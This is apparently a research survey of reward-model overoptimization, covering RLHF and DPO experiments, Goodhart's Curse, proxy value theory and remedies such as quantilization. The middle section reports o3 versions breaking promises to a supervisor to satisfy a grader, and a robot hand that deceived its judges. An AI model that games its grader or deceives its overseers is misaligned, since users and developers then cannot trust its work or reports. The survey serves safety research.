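Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter language model, and proxies with 70 and 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats. Later rounds avoided the collapse, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model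 from its original state each round worked best.

When they trained each reward model on only the newest comparisons, the later rounds still avoided the collapse, even though the amount of training data stayed constant. More data therefore cannot explain why those rounds avoided it. The cause was apparently the newer data, which came from answers that an optimized model had written, as the extremal explanation would predict.

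The results fit the formula for k rounds less well. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's model, which was the worst option in the experiment. The continued model overoptimized in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. But Wolf and colleagues trained for the full length in every round, whereas the formula divides one training run into shorter pieces. A fairer test would stop each round before the gold score peaks.

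### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model's probabilities then act as an implicit reward, which is high for any answer that has become much more likely than it was in the starting model.

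Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate was used in place of the gold score.

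The win rates also rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did so at all. With loose constraints, models often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the 2022 formula did. The hump has now appeared under several methods, but we can't tell from these data which of the two formulas describes it.

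Rafailov and colleagues also offer a simple explanation of how such training can go wrong. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and in the dataset one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's objective depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A model that splits its probability evenly between them is therefore optimal, but so is one that gives each the same tiny share and puts nearly everything on C, which nobody judged. In a small artificial example, they found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto answers absent from the data.

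### How much improvement can the comparisons support?

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help but gave no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, they prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

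σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt.

The K part is the standard limit on how far a small divergence can move the average of a normal variable. The logarithm comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best anyone can do is pick the top one of those 2pM. The largest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N), and here N is about 2pM.

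Choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair gets within a constant factor of this limit, so the gain scales as √min(log M, K). Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K leaves information in the data unused and a larger K risks overoptimization.

The theorem puts an upper bound on the gain, but it doesn't imply that harder selection lowers the true value. The proxy in the construction is the posterior mean of each answer's value given the comparisons. Selecting harder on a correct posterior mean never lowers the expected true value, though this isn't guaranteed for a trained reward model.

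For the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, they fitted four formulas to ten such peaks:

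| Peak gain grows in a straight line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Plain log M fits about as well as the proposed law, and slightly better (0.954 against 0.951) with noisy labels. This is unsurprising because log M only ranges from 6.4 to 12.6 in this experiment, and √log M is almost linear in log M over that range. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fits significantly better.

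In both versions, the gain grows slowly with extra data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer could not do. They got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers by proxy score, an idealized version of reinforcement learning, but they left real training and human preferences for later work.

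### A gold model is not a person

In the riddle example, the gold model scored the definition of a pothole above "A sponge". Experiments of this kind treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so they measure the mismatch between a proxy and its labels but not between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Human judges preferred the deceptive behavior, so a proxy that matched their labels perfectly would have rewarded it too.

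The gold model and the proxies in the 2022 study also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared some errors. If a reward model has less in common with people than those proxies had with their gold model, overoptimization, measured by real preferences, could start earlier than the study's curves suggest. Aouad and colleagues reduced this concern by using a gold model and proxies from different model families, but their gold model was still a neural network.

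Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws could break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which is adversarial Goodhart. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. More recent models reason about how they will be graded, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's beliefs about how it will be graded change what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives a longer account.

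One experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. One copy of each version was trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

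| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader wanted completion | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the grader appeared to reward. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers on neutral choices of coding style also rose during training, though the rise was uncertain on some sets. In a hand-picked transcript, a late version was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after coming across a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

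Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this tendency growing during training comes from a single run of one model family. They mostly used short programming tasks, and the grader in their documents was an automatic code grader. They did not track proxy and gold scores as the 2022 study did, so we can't tell from their results whether the 2022 curves would fit such a model. The curves may not fit, because they describe models that drift gradually toward a reward model's errors, and a model that can work out what its grader rewards might find those errors much sooner.

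## Does optimizing hard for a learned proxy of human values amplify its errors?

A powerful optimizer tends to choose options that its proxy overrates, because it selects for high proxy scores, but an overrated option can still be good. The clearest way to get a bad result is for the proxy to ignore something people value that the optimizer can use up to raise its score. Treating the proxy as uncertain reduces the danger, provided that the possibilities the optimizer considers include the right values.

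### The "Goodhart's Curse" argument

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the optimizer's curse applied to an AI's values. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People have true values V, and some learning process gives an AI a value function U that approximates them.
2. The approximation is imperfect, so U overrates some options.
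3. The AI picks the option with the highest U, and overrated options are more common among top scorers than among options in general.
4. A more capable AI searches more options, including ones nobody thought of when training U, so it finds larger errors.
5. The option it picks is therefore likely to be bad.

Selection alone supports the argument only through step 3. With independent normal noise, step 4 also holds, but step 5 does not follow, because the winner's true value grows along with its error. Arbital credits this observation to Garrabrant and says that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". The later theorems about heavy-tailed error supply one condition, but under them the true value falls only to the average of the options.

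The article also gives a numerical example in which picking the action with the highest estimated value is much worse than picking at random. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good actions will be around $12, and at least one bad action will beat it about 90% of the time. Picking the highest estimate therefore loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random.

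Selection does harm here because the actions with the noisiest estimates are also the bad ones. If all ten actions were worth $10, the same selection would do no harm. A learned value function is probably least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Those situations may well also be worse for people than familiar ones, but this is a separate assumption.

Another example is an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, so the proxy ranks it above the status quo. But filling space with microscopic smiley faces might produce about 10³⁰ times as many. A weak optimizer can't do that, so the flaw appears only once the optimizer is very capable.

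### What happens to values the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a precise model of neglected values. It describes the world as a list of features and assumes that people want more of each one and that every feature uses up some limited resource. The proxy rewards only some of the features.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality only. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no feature can go below zero. One possible path is:

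| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score (U) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

This has the same rise and fall as the overoptimization curves, but without any noise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. Otherwise the optimizer could raise its score by giving up a little of an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

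They also prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall far enough. Their condition is that, for any given level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact, so no feature can rise or fall without limit within it.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Take two features, x and y, with V = x + y and U = x. Resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. The best affordable state has both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. If the optimizer spends unused resources before taking any from y, the true value changes like this:

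| Start (x, y) | True value at start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6.00 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.25 |

Compactness holds in both cases, but complete optimization still improves on (2, 2) because y cannot fall below zero. The condition is therefore too weak to guarantee harm. It is also too strong, because it excludes any value function with a lower bound, and an optimizer can still do harm under such a function.

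Neth proposes two conditions instead. "Minimal Balance" holds if every best feasible state keeps some feature the proxy omits above its minimum. It implies that the proxy's optimum is worse than the best feasible state. "Actual Balance" holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state that minimizes it is worse than today's. It implies that optimizing the proxy completely eventually leaves people worse off than they started. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2).

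Actual Balance seems plausible for human values, since few people would accept a world with no friendship or no freedom in exchange for more of everything else. But it applies only if the proxy ignores a feature completely. Neth points out that a proxy might instead cover every feature but get the weights wrong. In the two-feature example, a proxy of x + 0.5y undervalues y by half, but maximizing it gives a true value of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. With a weight of 0.1 on y, the true value is 5.05. y falls to zero only when its weight is below about 0.05.

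So hard optimization doesn't always amplify a small error. Here each extra unit of x carries a larger penalty than the last, which keeps the optimizer near a balance. With other trade-offs, a small error can be ruinous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal worth a large reward M. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so the average reward from doing so is low. If the proxy credits the intermediate goal with M/20, the agent gets a higher average proxy reward by staying there forever, although the true reward there is −1.

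A reward model trained on human judgments probably gives some weight to everything the judges could see and cared about, but it may give none to effects they couldn't see, such as what an answer does to its reader a year later. How far these models apply to learned proxies therefore depends largely on what the judges missed.

### When does a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

Ending up with an average option is harmless if the options are a language model's ordinary answers. But if the options are all the futures a superintelligent system could bring about, the average may be terrible, because most ways of arranging the world contain nothing people value.

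Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a theory on this difference in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows how its environment works and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. A robot that moves without any knowledge of its environment or of human values will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an objective unrelated to human values might rearrange the whole world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s, set between the performance levels of these two robots.

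They prove that a proxy can keep such an agent above the threshold only if it contains at least this many bits of information about true values:

(1/a) · [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and q is the average true value of optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach, so the proxy has to identify good ones for many situations.

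With s = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about values, but not obviously impossible to provide. Marklund and colleagues give an example with far larger numbers, in which an agent maintains software for an energy grid and an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

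The estimate relies heavily on the assumption that knowing one outcome's value reveals nothing about any other's. If that were true, nobody could train a useful reward model. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share the same value, so that knowing one cluster's value reveals nothing about another's. It argues that the requirement stays about as large if each cluster's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

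This is also an extreme assumption. If a cluster has a million outcomes and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%. The factor 1/a then drops from a million to less than two. A value system that generalizes well could therefore need much less information than the theorem suggests, though nobody has shown how much less.

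The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes its proxy perfectly and that nobody revises the proxy later. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that stop learning before deployment, which may not be maximizing anything. They also leave open whether continual feedback from people would avert the danger.

A second result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents with limited capability. Suppose an agent starts with a random choice among harmless policies and shifts toward those with higher proxy scores, subject to a KL penalty. Each policy's probability is then proportional to its starting probability times e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimization pressure. As λ begins to rise from zero, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value across the starting policies.

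If the covariance is positive, light optimization helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy and some λ do better than the starting point, as long as the harmless policies sometimes differ in value. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is or how a developer could find the right optimization pressure without measuring true value.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy refined their terms in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The upper reference point is now the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is "orthogonal value", the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the video game Minecraft, such a course of events might leave random blocks where a city would otherwise stand.

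The degree of catastrophe is how far performance falls from the upper point toward the lower one. In a small grid example, these points are 7.8 and 0, so a performance of 7.7 is about 1% of the way down and 3.9 is halfway. This measure can distinguish a broken vase from the ruin of a civilization, which the two-feature model cannot do. It adds no new conditions under which an agent would cause a catastrophe.

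### Does uncertainty about the proxy solve the problem?

Using the posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, so an obvious remedy is to give the AI a probability distribution over possible value functions and have it maximize the expected value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that if an AI properly accounts for all our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Abram Demski, writing with Garrabrant, had advised people to "just use Bayes" against regressional Goodhart.

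Demski later retracted this in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* The correction works if the prior is objectively right, or at least if the estimates are calibrated, meaning no rule for moving high or low estimates up or down could systematically improve them. Bayesian updating ensures calibration only under further assumptions, usually that one of the hypotheses in the prior is true. An AI also becomes calibrated through experience, so calibration offers little protection in extreme cases it has rarely seen.

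Demski also argues that averaging many slightly wrong value functions may just produce another slightly wrong one. Even if the true function is in the mixture, the optimizer may choose an option that scores badly on it. Suppose every candidate function scores options from 0 to 1, and the true one has a probability of 0.3. Option A scores 0.6 on all of them. Option B scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others. Option B has the higher expected score, 0.7 against 0.6, so the AI picks it even though it has no true value.

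The AI is certain to avoid options that score 0 on the true function only if that function's probability is above one half. The AI could then get more than half a point by choosing the option that scores highest on the true function, while any option that scores 0 on it would get less than half a point. Demski adds that plausible candidates would probably agree on a great deal, since they all have to fit the same evidence about people, so the worst case may be unlikely.

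Armstrong replied that this analysis assumes value is roughly linear in resources. If losing any key ingredient of a good life makes the true score collapse, sacrificing one sharply lowers the expected score. In the example, if option B scored −3 on the true function, its expected score would fall to −0.2 and the AI would choose option A. Armstrong suggested a value function that behaves like the minimum of many features, so that more of one cannot make up for the loss of another. This would protect a feature even if its weight were somewhat wrong, but only if the function included that feature.

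Armstrong also describes a case where optimizing the most likely proxy is the best policy. A robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. There is a 50.1% chance that only time on the left square has value and a 49.9% chance that only time on the right does, and the robot can't learn which. Staying on the left earns 0.501 per turn on average. Walking back and forth earns 0.25, because the robot spends half its turns on the middle square.

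Someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted this policy before learning which square was likelier, even though it looks unfair to the second possibility. If each further turn on a square is worth a little less than the one before, the best policy instead keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong concludes that people fear this kind of optimization because they know things about their values, such as diminishing returns, that the proxy leaves out.

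A commenter on Demski's post argued that an uncertain AI would ask people before doing anything that would be very bad under some plausible value function. Demski agreed that it would investigate, but answered that asking has downsides and that some hypotheses might fit all the evidence the AI could gather. In Demski's view, the AI would eventually stop asking and optimize the remaining mixture of hypotheses.

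Arbital describes a related problem. Suppose developers define human values as whatever human brains want most, in some technical sense. While the AI knows little about brains, it is cautious and treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence. Once it has scanned a brain, it may conclude that the definition favors giving everyone heroin. Because it is now certain what the definition favors, it no longer treats the shouting as useful evidence, even though the gap between what the developers wrote and what they meant hasn't narrowed.

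The 2023 *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research program, reaches a similar conclusion with toy models. In one model, the error is normally distributed, but its spread varies between options. The expected true value is highest at moderate scores and falls toward the average at very high ones, so an agent with correct beliefs would avoid the highest-scoring options. An agent with incorrect beliefs maximizes only an estimate of the posterior mean, which is itself a proxy, so optimizing it brings regressional Goodhart back. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* goes further and rejects the idea that precise probabilities can capture all uncertainty.

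The objections show that a prior over value functions gives no guarantee, but not that it is useless. An AI that gives some weight to a neglected value will often protect it, and in the two-feature example a weight of only 0.1 was enough.

### Limiting the search

Another approach is to optimize less. Neth considers stopping whenever true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires people to tell when things are getting worse, not to measure true value exactly, but the damage may be delayed or have other causes.

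Quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits optimization in advance. The designer chooses a distribution of actions that is safe on average, such as the actions a person might take, and the AI picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of it. With f = 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution, which is the same limit as for best-of-100. A one-in-a-million disaster therefore has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per choice, however badly the proxy overrates it.

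More generally, if the proxy overrates the original actions by c on average, counting underestimates as zero, it overrates the AI's choices by at most c/f on average. Demski likes that this links trust to optimization, because a designer with a more accurate proxy can safely use a smaller fraction f.

One commenter objected that even the top 1% of all possible arrangements of Earth's atoms would be nearly worthless. Demski answered that quantilization samples from actions or plans, not arrangements of atoms. A robot sending random commands to its motors is very unlikely to rearrange the planet.

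The guarantee weakens with repetition. Over 10,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster in the example could be as high as 63%. The guarantee also depends on finding a safe starting distribution. An action that is safe when a person takes it once may not be safe when millions of copies of an AI take it at the same time.
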